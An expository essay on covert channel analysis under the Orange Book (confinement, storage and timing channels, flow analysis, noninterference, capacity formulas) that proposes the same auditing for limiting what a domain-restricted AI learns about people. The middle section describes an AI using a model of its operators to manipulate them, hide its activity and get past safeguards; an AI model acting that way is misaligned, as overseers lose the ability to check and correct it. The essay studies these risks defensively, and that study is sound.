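# Covert Channel Bandwidth Auditing in Trusted Computers as a Precedent for Limiting What an AI Learns from Its Inputs

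## Covert channels and the Orange Book requirements

A covert channel is a path through a computer system that lets one running program (a process) pass information to another in violation of the system's security policy. Researchers working on shared computers described the problem in the early 1970s. In August 1983, the US Defense Department's Computer Security Center published criteria, which covered covert channels, for rating how far a buyer could trust an operating system with classified data. A lightly revised version became a department-wide standard in December 1985, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. Developers who wanted one of its higher ratings had to search their systems for covert channels, work out how fast each could leak information, and give administrators a way to record their use.

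### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Existing protection could keep the service from reading files the customer had not given it, but the service might still pass the data it was given to the program's owner. Lampson observed that wrong answers are evidence of a faulty computation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

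In his cruder examples, the service remembers the data until its owner next calls it, writes them to a file in the owner's directory, or sends the owner's program a message. An operating system can forbid all of these and still leave subtler leaks open. For example, many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it. Suppose the owner has a file that the service may only read. The service sends one bit by either opening the file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program receives the bit by trying to open the file for writing, which fails if the service has it open. With two more files to signal when each side has finished, the service can send a steady stream of data even though it is not allowed to write to anyone.

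The service can also leak data through system load. It can vary how heavily it uses the disk or how often it makes the system fetch pages of memory, and a program running at the same time can detect the changes in the machine's speed. Other users disturb the signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still get the message through as long as the service has any effect on the machine's speed, though the rate may be very low. Even the bill that the owner receives for the customer's use of the service could carry a few bits or tens of bits.

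Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. This would work, but hardly any useful program could run that way. A confined program might instead call programs under the same confinement or programs that the customer trusts, and the trusted programs must include the core of the operating system. That core must then block every leak through its own services, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all. To stop leaks through the bill and the system load, he proposed that the customer specify in advance how the service should look from outside, and that the operating system slow the program or make dummy disk accesses to match. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of bounding the channel's capacity, which evaluators in the 1980s largely adopted.

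Two years after Lampson, Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* connected the problem to military rules for classified data. An operating system that provably stops borrowed programs from writing to storage in breach of a formal policy would close the leaks through files and messages. Leaks through time were harder to close, because a program and its author can both observe time. Lipner suggested a scheme for closing these too, but concluded that it would carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", whereas storage leaks could be closed with little loss of efficiency. Hook (2007) quotes this conclusion for students in *Confinement*.

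Saltzer's *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) showed that one of the two rules Lipner thought sufficient to close storage channels can itself open a leak. The first rule, the "*-property", forbids a program to write anything at a lower classification than the data it may be reading. The second, the "high water mark" rule, gives each new object, such as a file, the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. The leak arises under the high water mark rule if less classified programs can detect that new objects exist, whatever their labels. A confined program can then send ten bits by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects for a less classified program to count.

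### High, Low and the Trojan horse

In the military setting, each process and file has a security level. Two levels are enough for this discussion: High, whose information the policy protects, and Low, which must not receive it. Under the Orange Book rule, a process may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so information can move up but not down. Files, tapes and messages are overt channels, meant for the authorized transfer of data. The system labels each one and checks the label at every use. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a memo for the developers of the Multics operating system, described the search for a covert channel as a search for something that processes can change and sense but that has no label.

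The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Everything outside it may come from anyone, so it may include a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly serving an attacker. In Loepere's account, an author with a low clearance writes a useful application and a user with a high clearance runs it. The program then also reads classified files and signals their contents to a second program that the author runs at Low. Loepere noted that even on secure systems, most programs probably come from people with comparatively low clearances.

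Covert channels matter only where the system imposes the security policy on everyone. Gligor (1993) explains in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the National Computer Security Center, that where users set the permissions on their own files, a Trojan horse acting for a user does not need a covert channel, because it can copy the data to a place the Trojan horse's author can read.

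In a storage channel, one process changes a stored value or status and another reads it, directly or indirectly. Gligor's example relies on Unix's refusal to remove a directory that has files in it. A Low process creates a directory inside one of its own and has it relabelled High, after which Low can no longer look inside. A High process then puts a file in the directory to send a 1, or leaves it empty to send a 0. Low tries to remove the directory and reads an error message as 1 and success as 0. Multics did not have this channel because it allowed a directory to be removed with everything beneath it. Adopting the same behaviour in Unix would break programs that depend on the refusal.

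In a timing channel, one process changes how long something takes and another measures the time. A processor shared by many users gives each a turn, typically of 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. High and Low agree beforehand on a series of moments. At each one, High runs to send a 1 and sleeps to send a 0. Low tries to run at the same moments and checks a clock. Only one of them can use the processor at a time, so a delay means that High was running. Rewording the TCB's specification cannot remove this channel as long as the two levels share the processor. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) traced many channels to the way systems allocate resources among levels, and argued that other strategies could avoid them with some loss of efficiency.

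Gligor saw no fundamental difference in theory between storage and timing channels and kept the two names only for consistency with the Orange Book. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the two processes synchronize by reading a clock instead of stored values. The meaning of "covert" has also changed. Lampson used it only for paths not intended for communication, such as system load, and put storage and the bill (a permitted message that can carry hidden information) in separate categories. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* describes the later usage, in which storage and timing channels are both covert, while hiding unauthorized information in a permitted message, such as Lampson's bill, counts as information hiding.

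### Bits, noise and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Ten bits identify one of 1,024 possibilities, so Saltzer's program could send ten bits by creating anywhere from 0 to 1,023 objects.

A channel is noiseless if the receiver reads every symbol correctly with probability 1. The directory channel is noiseless because High and Low can use a private directory that no other user can disturb. The processor channel is noisy on a busy machine because a third process may make Low wait. Adding redundancy to the message lets the receiver correct the errors but lowers the rate. Capacity is the highest rate at which any code can send information reliably, in bits per second or bits per use. If one round of the directory trick took 20 milliseconds and carried one bit, the channel would carry 50 bits per second.

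The Orange Book uses "bandwidth" to mean a channel's information rate in bits per second, which Gligor called an abuse of terminology. In communications engineering, bandwidth is a property of an analog signal, measured in hertz, that limits the information rate but is not the same thing. The Orange Book requires the *maximum* bandwidth of each channel, which is its capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information. Evaluators therefore needed the rate that the best possible sender could achieve, not the speed a developer reached with a clumsy test program.

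### What each class demanded

The Orange Book ranks systems in four divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A (verified protection), and splits some of them into classes. Covert channel requirements begin at class B2, and higher classes add more.

| Class | Channels to search for | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage | A maximum bandwidth for each channel, by measurement or engineering estimate; the ability to audit events that storage channels exploit; documentation and test results |
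| B3 | Storage and timing | The same search and estimate for timing channels |
| A1 | Storage and timing | Formal methods in the analysis; a justification for every known channel that remains |

At B2, the documentation had to present the results of the analysis, the trade-offs of restricting the channels, and the bandwidth of any known storage channel whose use the audit mechanism could not detect. Test reports had to show how well the developer's methods of slowing channels worked. B3 extended the search beyond storage channels, but the specific duty to audit channels still covered only storage channels. B3 also required a general alarm to notify an administrator when suspicious events passed a threshold. If the events continued, the system had to take the least disruptive action that would end them.

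An A1 system had the same functions as a B3 system but had to be backed by stronger evidence. Developers had to search for covert channels using formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of a precise specification of the TCB, though the Department of Defense let them use informal techniques to identify timing channels. Gligor advised them to analyse the source code too, since channels might otherwise go undetected, unless they had already done so when showing that the code matched the specification.

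None of these binding passages sets a speed limit. The well-known figures of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second come from a separate part of the Orange Book, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which uses "should" rather than the "shall" of the criteria. According to Millen, there were never any requirements on leakage rates, only guidelines, and those kept changing. On the binding text alone, a system with a fast channel could earn a B2 rating if its developer had found, measured and documented the channel. Loepere's memo, however, treats limiting the channels as a B2 requirement and prescribes a response for each range of speeds as though the figures were compulsory, so the guideline may have had more force among developers than its wording gave it.

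### An AI with little knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) proposed a similar boundary for AI safety in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They urged researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that does not model humans, meaning that it has not learned to represent what people want, approve of or are likely to do. Most safety research at the time instead tried to have the system learn human preferences from human behaviour and judgment.

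Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's case concerns whether people can check an AI's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the plan before it is built. If the AI knows a great deal about transit and little about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have put some of its effort into making the plan look good, and the inspectors learn less from their inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The argument is somewhat weaker where a machine can check the answer, as it can a formal proof, because the AI then has no human judge to please.

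Their argument about manipulation still holds in that case. A good psychological model of its operators would be very useful to a system for hiding its activity or getting past their safeguards, and Kumar and Garrabrant hold that a small design change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. Bugs also become more dangerous. An error that flips the sign of the objective would make a puzzle-solving system bad at puzzles, but it could make a system that pursues human preferences work against them. One can add that overseers may be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it looks a good deal harder to tell whether it is modeling people innocently or in order to deceive them.

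Kumar and Garrabrant did not offer their arguments as decisive, and they raise several of the serious objections themselves. It is hard to specify a useful task completely without relying on the machine to understand what its users mean. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks. Overseers who grade a system's reasoning step by step, and not just its results, also teach it a good deal about how they judge. These problems are least serious in a technical field with clear standards of success, so the natural candidate is a domain-restricted AI, built to work in a single technical field and to hold as little knowledge of people as possible.

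An AI's makers can keep human writing out of its training data, for instance by training it in an artificial environment that a program generates, but it still receives information about people when someone uses it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. A mathematician's query overtly states a problem, but the same text also shows which problems people care about, what notation they prefer and what mistakes they make, and the hour at which it arrives gives some indication of when they work. Feedback is even more revealing, because a record of which answers users accepted shows what persuades them, which the AI should not learn according to the argument from independent checking.

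In the older vocabulary, the people are High and the AI is Low. The query resembles Lampson's bill, a permitted message that also carries extra information, except that the people, unlike a Trojan horse, do not intend to send the extra information. The analysis also applies beyond military secrets. Gligor considered covert channels relevant to any boundary meant to prevent the flow of information, including boundaries meant to block illicit inputs rather than leaks. Kumar and Garrabrant state the aim as low mutual information between what the system knows and what humans prefer. Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and a channel's capacity per use is the largest mutual information between its input and output that any choice of inputs can produce.

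Someone auditing such a boundary would have the same tasks as a developer seeking an Orange Book rating, and could take them in the same order:

1. Find the paths by which information about people can reach the AI.
2. Estimate the capacity of each path.
3. Set a limit on how much leakage is tolerable.
4. Close the paths that exceed the limit, or slow them down.
5. Audit the use of the paths that remain, and test whether the controls work.

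## Finding the channels

A system can obey all its access rules and still have covert channels. Millen learned this early on, just after proving that an experimental kernel (the core of an operating system) satisfied the formal model of those rules. The kernel's designer then explained how a High process could signal to a Low one by using up the disk quota. The proof didn't cover this channel because it applied only to labeled objects, such as files, and the space left in the quota had no label.

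Gligor represents a covert channel as a variable inside the TCB, an operation with which High can alter it, and an operation with which Low can view it. The operations are the requests that the TCB accepts from ordinary programs, such as opening a file or starting a process. In the quota channel, the variable is the space left. High alters it by writing files, and Low views it by trying to write a file and noting whether the request fails. Each side may need more than one operation, because the two processes often have to restore the starting conditions before sending the next bit. A good search also locates the places in the code where developers can later insert delays, noise or audit records.

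The choice of document to analyse turned out to matter about as much as the choice of method. Analysts can look for channels in the system's manuals, specification or source code. Every system has manuals, but they leave out how the TCB works inside and may be written only after it is too late to change the design. A specification comes earlier and has more detail. Source code has the most detail but takes the most labour to analyse.

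### Information-flow analysis

The oldest family of methods traces how information moves from one variable to another, statement by statement. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. A flow can also be implicit, as in "if v = k then w := b else w := c". If b and c differ, anyone who knows both can tell from the final value of w whether v was equal to k, even though nothing copied v.

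Analysts apply a policy to these flows: if information flows from x to y, y's security level must be at least as high as x's. For "a := b", the formula is level(a) ≥ level(b). A tool joins the formulas along each path through an operation and passes the result to a theorem prover. If the prover cannot establish a formula, someone has to examine that flow by hand.

This kind of analysis is fairly easy to automate, and developers can apply it to one operation at a time. It is "syntactic", meaning that it examines the form of statements and not what they do. It finds every flow in the text being analyzed, but it also raises false alarms. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) describes the verification of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system that evaluators judged against the A1 requirements for formal specification and verification. According to Gligor, the flow analysis of SCOMP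 left 68 formulas that nobody could prove, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another tool, Ina Flo, flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

The method raises these false alarms because it needs a security level for every variable, but the variables that covert channels use often have no fixed level. Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, IBM's high-security version of Unix. An operation that gives a process access to a message queue both sets and reads a variable called "mode". The variable's level depends on which process is making the request, so the prover cannot establish the formula. But the code checks the caller's permissions before it alters or reveals anything, which stops every illegal flow through the variable. A tool that analyzes only the form of the statements still raises an alarm, which an analyst can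 recognize as false by reading the code.

Millen recalls that people rarely used the flow tools of the period because they required formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing. Even with a specification, it could be very hard to trace an unproven formula in a large program back to the statements responsible for it.

### The shared resource matrix

In 1983, Richard Kemmerer proposed a method that needs no security levels for internal variables. The analyst draws a table with an operation in each row and a shared variable in each column. Each cell gets an R if the operation reads the variable and an M if it modifies it.

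A hypothetical system has one shared printer that any process can pause or restart. Once a minute the TCB copies the printer's status to a notice that any process can display.

| Operation | Who can request it | Printer status | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or restart the printer | Any process | M | |
| Refresh the notice | Only the TCB | R | M |
| Display the notice | Any process | | R |

So far neither column contains a channel. High can modify the printer's status, but only the TCB reads it. Low can read the notice, but only the TCB modifies it.

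The next step, called the transitive closure, adds indirect reads. If operation A reads x, and operation B sets x based on y, then A also reads y. Here, "display the notice" reads the notice, and "refresh the notice" sets the notice based on the printer's status. The analyst therefore adds an R for "display the notice" in the printer status column. That column now shows that High can modify the status with one operation and Low can read it with another. Information can pass through a long chain of variables, so the analyst repeats the rule until it adds nothing new.

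Someone then has to judge every column in which one process can modify what another can read and the policy forbids information to pass from the first to the second. The column is harmless if the two processes already have a legal channel, if the reader learns nothing useful, or if the sender and the receiver are the same process. Otherwise, it is a potential channel. In the example, High can pause the printer to send a 1 and leave it running to send a 0, and Low can read one bit a minute from the notice.

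Analysts can use the matrix on formal specifications, informal descriptions, source code and hardware. But Gligor points out two drawbacks of its lack of security levels. Analysts cannot show that a single operation is secure on its own, which makes it harder to check new operations as developers add them. The matrix may also include potential channels that flow analysis would have ruled out automatically. In 1993 no tool could build the matrix from source code, and building it by hand was slow and prone to error.

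Millen reports that people preferred the matrix to the flow tools because they could fill it in from just a summary of the system's commands, though he did not recommend doing so. Gligor's guide shows how much this shortcut can miss by comparing a matrix for three variables of the Xenix file system, based on the reference manuals, with the results of an automated analysis of Secure Xenix's source code. The matrix left out about half of the relevant operations for the variable that holds a file's mode, and a third of them for the table of open files. Even for the operations it included, more than half of the R and M entries came from the source code alone.

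The transitive closure does not help if analysts treat the TCB as a black box, because they have no internal flows to apply it to. In the printer example, the matrix would omit the channel if the manual described "display the notice" but not how the TCB writes the notice.

### Noninterference

In *Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby examined a toy kernel whose only policy was to isolate its users from one another. Neither a proof that the kernel obeyed its access rules nor an information-flow analysis was enough to show that it was secure. Rushby proposed instead proving that the shared system behaves towards each user like a machine with no other users.

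Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer expressed a similar idea as a precise condition in 1982. They treated the system as a machine that receives inputs (requests from processes) and returns an output to whichever process made the request. Let X and Y be two processes, and let w be any sequence of inputs that starts from the machine's initial state and ends with a request from Y. Write Y(w) for the output that Y then receives, and w/X for the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such w,

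Y(w) = Y(w/X).

Y always gets the output it would have got if X had never done anything, so Y can learn nothing from X.

In the printer example, X is High and Y is Low, and the printer is running at the start. Suppose High pauses the printer and Low immediately displays the notice. Low sees "running", as it would have without High's request. Now suppose the TCB refreshes the notice before Low displays it. Low sees "paused", but it would have seen "running" if High's request had been deleted. The two outputs differ, so High interferes with Low. The condition has to cover every sequence because the effect of an input may not appear until much later.

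Nobody can check every possible sequence. Goguen and Meseguer's 1984 "unwinding theorem" reduces the problem to single steps. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if Y would get the same output from the same request in both, and if any further input, applied to both, would lead to two states that are again equivalent for Y. By the theorem, X does not interfere with Y if and only if every input from X, in every state, leaves the machine in a state that is equivalent for Y to the previous one.

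To apply this, analysts usually give each variable a security level and assume that Low can see only the variables at its own level or below. Gligor lists what they must then prove:

- The outputs that Low receives depend only on variables that Low can see.
- An input from High does not change any variable that Low can see.
- No input lets a variable that Low cannot see affect one that it can.

The proof fails for the printer however the analyst labels its variables. If the status is Low, High changes a variable that Low can see when High pauses the printer. If the status is High and the notice is Low, refreshing the notice copies a hidden variable into a visible one. If both are High, Low's output depends on a hidden variable. In each case, the point where the proof fails shows the analyst where information leaks.

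Gligor lists the absence of false alarms as one advantage of noninterference. Millen is less sure, because the analyst first has to decide which parts of the machine's state Low can see, and anything but the best choice brings the false alarms back. Gligor also calls the method "optimistic" because its aim is to prove that there is no interference. This works much better for a trusted process that should be isolated than for a kernel full of shared variables. In 1993 no automated tool could handle a system of significant size. Researchers have since completed a computer-checked proof of this kind for the C code of a small general-purpose kernel, but they had to assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

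Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987), in *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System*, applied noninterference and the shared resource matrix to the same high-level design, Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. They compared the two methods' strengths and weaknesses and drew up criteria for an ideal tool, which suggests that neither method met them. Gligor cites their work for the finding that a real operating system does not quite achieve noninterference. If that is the usual result, the practical value of noninterference analysis is the list of places where the proof fails.

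### Source code and the meaning of its checks

Another approach also traces flows but applies the security rules last. The analyst first works out from the source code which operations can alter or reveal each kernel variable, including any variable the code refers to by several names. The analyst then applies the access rules, as the code implements them, to the flows that remain. By then the analyst knows which labelled objects each flow connects, so the message-queue flow in Secure Xenix would raise no alarm. The analysis also shows where in the code to put delays and audit records.

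Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Jingsha He and Gligor then automated the search. Their tool breaks each C statement into flows, joins the flows into paths from one operation to another, and compares the paths with the system's security rules. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (1992) reports that the tool finds every potential storage channel in the source code and raises no false alarms of the kind that troubled the earlier tools.

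Timing channels were harder to find, and at the time people mostly looked for them without a general method. Kemmerer had listed minimum conditions for a timing channel, including that the sender and receiver share a resource and that both have access to a clock. But He and Gligor showed that these conditions were too strict. Suppose several processes are waiting for the processor, with the receiver last in line. The sender uses up something that the processes ahead need, which changes how long they run and so when the receiver starts. The receiver need not share any resource with the sender, and only the receiver needs a clock. An analyst relying on Kemmerer's conditions would have missed this channel.

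He and Gligor look for timing channels in source code by examining its branches and loops. If a program tests a variable to decide what to do next or how often to repeat something, the variable can affect how long the program runs. So if one operation changes a variable and another tests it in this way, the two may form a timing channel. An operation may also let its caller control how long it runs, for instance through a parameter that sets the number of repetitions. Any process that runs afterwards can then receive the signal by noting when it gets to run.

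This method also produces false alarms. Two branches may take exactly the same time, so that the variable leaks no information, but no program can determine this for all possible code. He and Gligor therefore assume that the times always differ. They also acknowledge that source code cannot reveal timing channels that come from the hardware. A statement that copies one variable to another looks the same whether the value is in main memory or on disk, but reading it from disk takes far longer. High can signal to Low by loading the value into memory or leaving it on disk.

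### Potential and real channels

A search of specifications or code produces a list of potential channels, some of which can never carry a message. Their flows would break a rule if two processes could use them, but no two processes can. They differ from false alarms of the SCOMP kind, in which the flow breaks no rule.

Gligor gives several examples from Unix. The operations "read" and "write" share an internal function, which takes a parameter showing which of the two called it. Analyzing the function by itself reveals flows that occur only during writing, which a process calling "read" can never cause. The operation "fork", which starts a new process, changes the table of open files only by raising the count of processes that use a file. The known way to signal through the table is to fill it, and "fork" does not add an entry.

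Whether a channel works can also depend on the system's state. If a file does not exist, the operation "creat" makes it and uses up one of a limited number of file records. If the file exists, "creat" empties it, which frees disk space but leaves the number of file records unchanged. The variable that carries the signal therefore depends on whether the file exists. To show that a channel is real, an analyst has to write out a full scenario: what High does to send a 0 or a 1, what Low does to tell them apart, and what state the system must be in at each step.

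People have to decide by hand which flows can really occur. He and Gligor note that this is equivalent to the halting problem, which means that no program can decide it in every case. Gligor did not think the manual work too heavy, because there are usually several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows through the TCB's interface. A working scenario proves that a channel is real, but an analyst who finds no scenario may simply have missed it. Some dismissals therefore have a weaker basis than the one for "read" and "write", where the code rules the flow out.

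### Why the list may be incomplete

Each method can be complete only for the description the analyst gives it. Flow analysis catches every flow in a specification, but the specification may not cover the whole system. In SCOMP, a significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the formal specification. This included code for debugging, auditing and performance monitoring, which the developers had considered irrelevant to security. Gligor warned that such code may contain variables that provide storage channels.

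Source-code analysis closes that gap for storage channels in software, but it doesn't cover hardware, where researchers later found many more channels. A noninterference proof likewise applies only to a model of the machine. If the model includes what each reply contains but not when it arrives, the proof doesn't show that timing channels are absent. Researchers can add detail to the model, but they can't prove that it includes everything that one program can change and another can detect.

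The Orange Book therefore requires a "thorough search", not a complete list. Gligor took this to rule out undocumented, improvised methods that evaluators could not repeat on test cases of their own choosing. He recommended analyzing the source code for class B2, even though the rules did not require it. For B3, he advised developers to work through timing scenarios for every independent source of time in the system, including input/output processors, so that they would not overlook a whole class of channels.

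### Automated searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent tools mostly look for side channels, in which an attacker works out what a victim is doing from unintended side effects. A Trojan horse could often produce the same effects deliberately, so these tools are relevant to covert channels too.

In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) used random tests to check noninterference in the processor, which source-code analysis leaves out. Their tool generates random programs that cross a security boundary, such as the one between the kernel and an ordinary program, and runs each one on a real processor with different data. It measures the traces left in the processor's internal state, such as its cache (a small, fast memory). A simple model predicts what information each run should reveal. If the model predicts no visible difference between two sets of data but the measurements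 differ, the tool reports a leak. The measurements vary even with the same data, so the tool compares them statistically.

They tested six Intel and AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days and found four new leaks. One of these exposed a virtual machine's cached memory to another virtual machine, although the two are supposed to behave like separate computers. The tool also detected every known type of leak across these boundaries that could show up in their set-up. It raised only two false alarms, far fewer than the 116 that flow analysis raised on twenty lines, but the two methods fail in different ways. Flow analysis flags anything that might be a leak, while random testing reports only measured differences and can miss leaks that the random programs do not trigger or that leave no trace in the part of the processor being measured.

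Language models can now help suggest possible channels, a step that used to depend on an expert's guesses. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, had a model read documentation for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and suggest measurements through which an ordinary app might learn what the user was doing in other apps. A separate verifier checked that each suggestion agreed with the documentation, that an app without special permissions could carry it out, and that the results differed measurably between user activities. Rejected suggestions went back to the model with the reasons, so that it could avoid similar mistakes. The search found 39 previously unreported measurements across 24 system interfaces.

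These measurements also give some idea of how incomplete an expert list can be. Using all the channels, the system could identify which of 100 apps was in use 98.1% of the time. When Xu and colleagues excluded every channel that earlier studies of iOS had reported, accuracy fell only to 95.0%. For identifying which of 100 websites the user was visiting, it fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. Closing every channel on the published list would therefore have done very little to prevent this identification. The new search may well have gaps too, because it also starts from documentation and could miss a channel that the documentation doesn't hint at.

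Xu and colleagues also had to work out what needed protecting, because private activities on a phone aren't labelled the way High data are in a military system. They had an AI agent explore the Android versions of popular apps as a user would, and a language model picked out activities that could reveal something personal, such as planning a trip or tracking one's health. They then looked for leaks about the same activities on iOS. An auditor of a domain-restricted AI would need to start in a similar way, because the information about people in a mathematician's query isn't labelled either.

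## Estimating how much a channel can carry

After finding a channel, a developer had to work out its capacity. Gligor describes two ways to calculate a rate from the time taken by each operation that High and Low would use. C. R. Tsai and Gligor published the quicker formula in 1988. Jonathan Millen published the more exact method in 1989, and Gligor suggests it for class A1, where the Orange Book requires formal methods.

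### Counting the possible messages

Millen's method rests on a definition from 1948. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured a noiseless channel by counting the messages a sender could choose from in a given time. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly time t. Choosing one of them conveys log₂ N(t) bits, so the capacity is

C = the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows.

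Suppose a 0 takes one unit of time and a 1 takes two. Every message of length t begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 units for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

There are 89 messages of length 10 and 10,946 of length 20, or 0.65 and 0.67 bit per unit of time. For long messages, the count grows by a constant factor x with each extra unit. Substituting x^t for N(t) and dividing by x^t gives 1 = x^(−1) + x^(−2). The solution is x = 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bit per unit. A sender who used 0s and 1s equally often would send only one bit per 1.5 units, or 0.667 bit per unit. A sender reaches capacity by using the quicker symbol about 62% of the time.

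Shannon also covered channels in which the available symbols, and the time they take, depend on what came before. In a telegraph, for example, one space cannot follow another. Covert channels need this extension because the time to send a bit usually depends on the previous bit. Suppose High sends a 1 by filling a shared table and a 0 by leaving an entry free. If the table is already full, High can send another 1 by doing nothing, but has to free an entry to send a 0.

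Millen modelled such a channel with two states, "full" and "free", and a time for each of the four possible steps: a for full to full, b for full to free, c for free to full and d for free to free. Let F(t) be the number of messages of length t that start with the table full, and G(t) the number that start with an entry free. Then

F(t) = F(t − a) + G(t − b)

G(t) = F(t − c) + G(t − d).

The reasoning is the same as before. A message that starts with the table full begins either with a 1, which takes time a and leaves the table full, or with a 0, which takes time b and leaves an entry free. For large t, both counts grow by the same factor x per unit of time, so F(t) is roughly A·x^t and G(t) is roughly B·x^t for some constants A and B. Substituting these and dividing by x^t gives

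A(x^(−a) − 1) + B·x^(−b) = 0

A·x^(−c) + B(x^(−d) − 1) = 0.

Setting A and B to zero solves the equations but would mean that there are no messages. Any other solution requires the determinant of the equations to be zero. For two equations, this means that the product of the first and last coefficients equals the product of the other two:

(1 − x^(−a))(1 − x^(−d)) = x^(−(b + c)).

If several values of x satisfy this, the largest determines the capacity, because its term outgrows the others. The constants A and B don't affect the long-run rate, so the capacity is log₂ x.

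### Two channels in Secure Xenix

Gligor's two examples use times measured on an IBM PS/2 Model 80 running Secure Xenix. In one of them, High and Low share the inode table, where the kernel keeps a record of each file in use. High sends a 1 by opening a file, which takes the last entry, or a 0 by closing one, which frees an entry. Low then tries to open a file of its own. If it gets an error, it records a 1. If the attempt succeeds, it records a 0 and closes the file to free the entry for the next round.

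Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, closing one takes 0.2, and each switch from one process to the other takes 3. Every bit needs two switches, one to Low and one back to High. Sending a 1 after a 1 takes 6 + 12 = 18 milliseconds, because the only file operation is Low's failed attempt to open the file. Sending a 1 after a 0 takes 30, because High also has to open a file.

In the other example, the directory channel described earlier, High either puts a file in a directory or leaves the directory empty, and Low tries to remove the directory. This channel is far slower, mainly because a failed removal takes about three seconds.

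| Last bit | Next bit | Inode table (ms) | Directory (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 3,026 |
| 1 | 0 | 18.4 | 468 |
| 0 | 0 | 18.2 | 446 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 3,056 |

For the inode table, Millen's equation becomes

(1 − x^(−18))(1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4).

Both sides equal about 0.202 when x is 1.03356. The logarithm of this root is 0.04763 bit per millisecond, so the capacity is 47.63 bits per second.

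Tsai and Gligor's formula needs no equation-solving:

rate = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs).

Here Ts is the average time High takes to set the variable, Tr is the average time Low takes to read it and restore the starting conditions, and Tcs is the time for one process switch. The factor b allows for other encodings and is normally 1. Tsai and Gligor assumed that 0s and 1s are equally common. For the inode table, Ts is 3.05 milliseconds, Tr is 12.1 milliseconds and the two switches take 6 milliseconds. The total, 21.15 milliseconds, is the average of the four times in the table, and the rate is 47.28 bits per second. Millen's figure is less than 1% higher because his ideal sender repeats the previous bit about 55% of the time, which avoids some of the slow changes from 0 to 1.

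For the directory, the average time is 1,749 milliseconds and the simple formula gives 0.572 bit per second. Millen's equation is

(1 − x^(−3026))(1 − x^(−446)) = x^(−3524).

The guide correctly gives the root as 1.00051598 but then gives the capacity as 0.512 bit per second. It should be 1,000 × log₂ 1.00051598, or about 0.744. Even without this calculation, 0.512 must be too low, because capacity is the maximum rate and a sender who uses 0s and 1s equally often achieves 0.572. The cause of the error is unclear. Using the natural logarithm by mistake would give 0.516, which is close to the printed figure but not equal to it.

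The higher rate comes from having fewer three-second failures. The best sender sends a 1 only about one time in five. Each symbol then carries a little under 0.735 bit instead of a full bit, but the average time per symbol falls from 1,749 to 987 milliseconds.

The error would probably not have changed how anyone treated this channel, because 0.512, 0.572 and 0.744 all lie between two of the Orange Book guideline's thresholds, 0.1 and 1 bit per second. But the correct figure is 45% higher than the printed one, and an error of that size would matter for a channel just under a threshold. Evaluators could have caught the error by using both methods and rejecting any "maximum" below the simple formula's result.

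Gligor reports that the two methods generally differed by at most 20% on Secure Xenix when a 0 and a 1 took similar times to send. The gap grows as the times become less equal. If a 0 takes one unit of time and a 1 takes 100, the simple formula gives 0.020 bits per unit, while counting messages gives 0.049, about two and a half times as much. Such unequal times are common where developers have slowed a channel by delaying only the error message, and the three-second failed removal appears to be an example. A developer who checked the slowed channel with the simple formula would overestimate the delay's effect.

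Gligor also preferred Millen's method because, to fill in the four times, the developer has to write out exactly what High and Low do at each step. This makes it harder for two people to assume different set-up work and get different answers. The inode example is still questionable because it uses 12 milliseconds for both a successful and a failed "open", although Gligor remarks that a failed one is always quicker. With a shorter time for failures, the capacity would be somewhat above 47.63.

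### Adding noise

Both methods assume that Low reads every symbol correctly. When Low sometimes misreads, the number of possible messages is no longer a good measure, because Low may confuse one message with another. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the general formula

C = the maximum of I(X;Y) / E(T).

X is the symbol that High sends and Y is what Low observes. I(X;Y) is their mutual information, which is Low's uncertainty about the symbol before observing anything minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. E(T) is the average time per symbol. Both quantities depend on how often High uses each symbol, so the maximum is over all possible symbol frequencies. High has to maximize the ratio rather than I(X;Y) alone, because the mix of symbols that conveys the most bits per use may also be slow.

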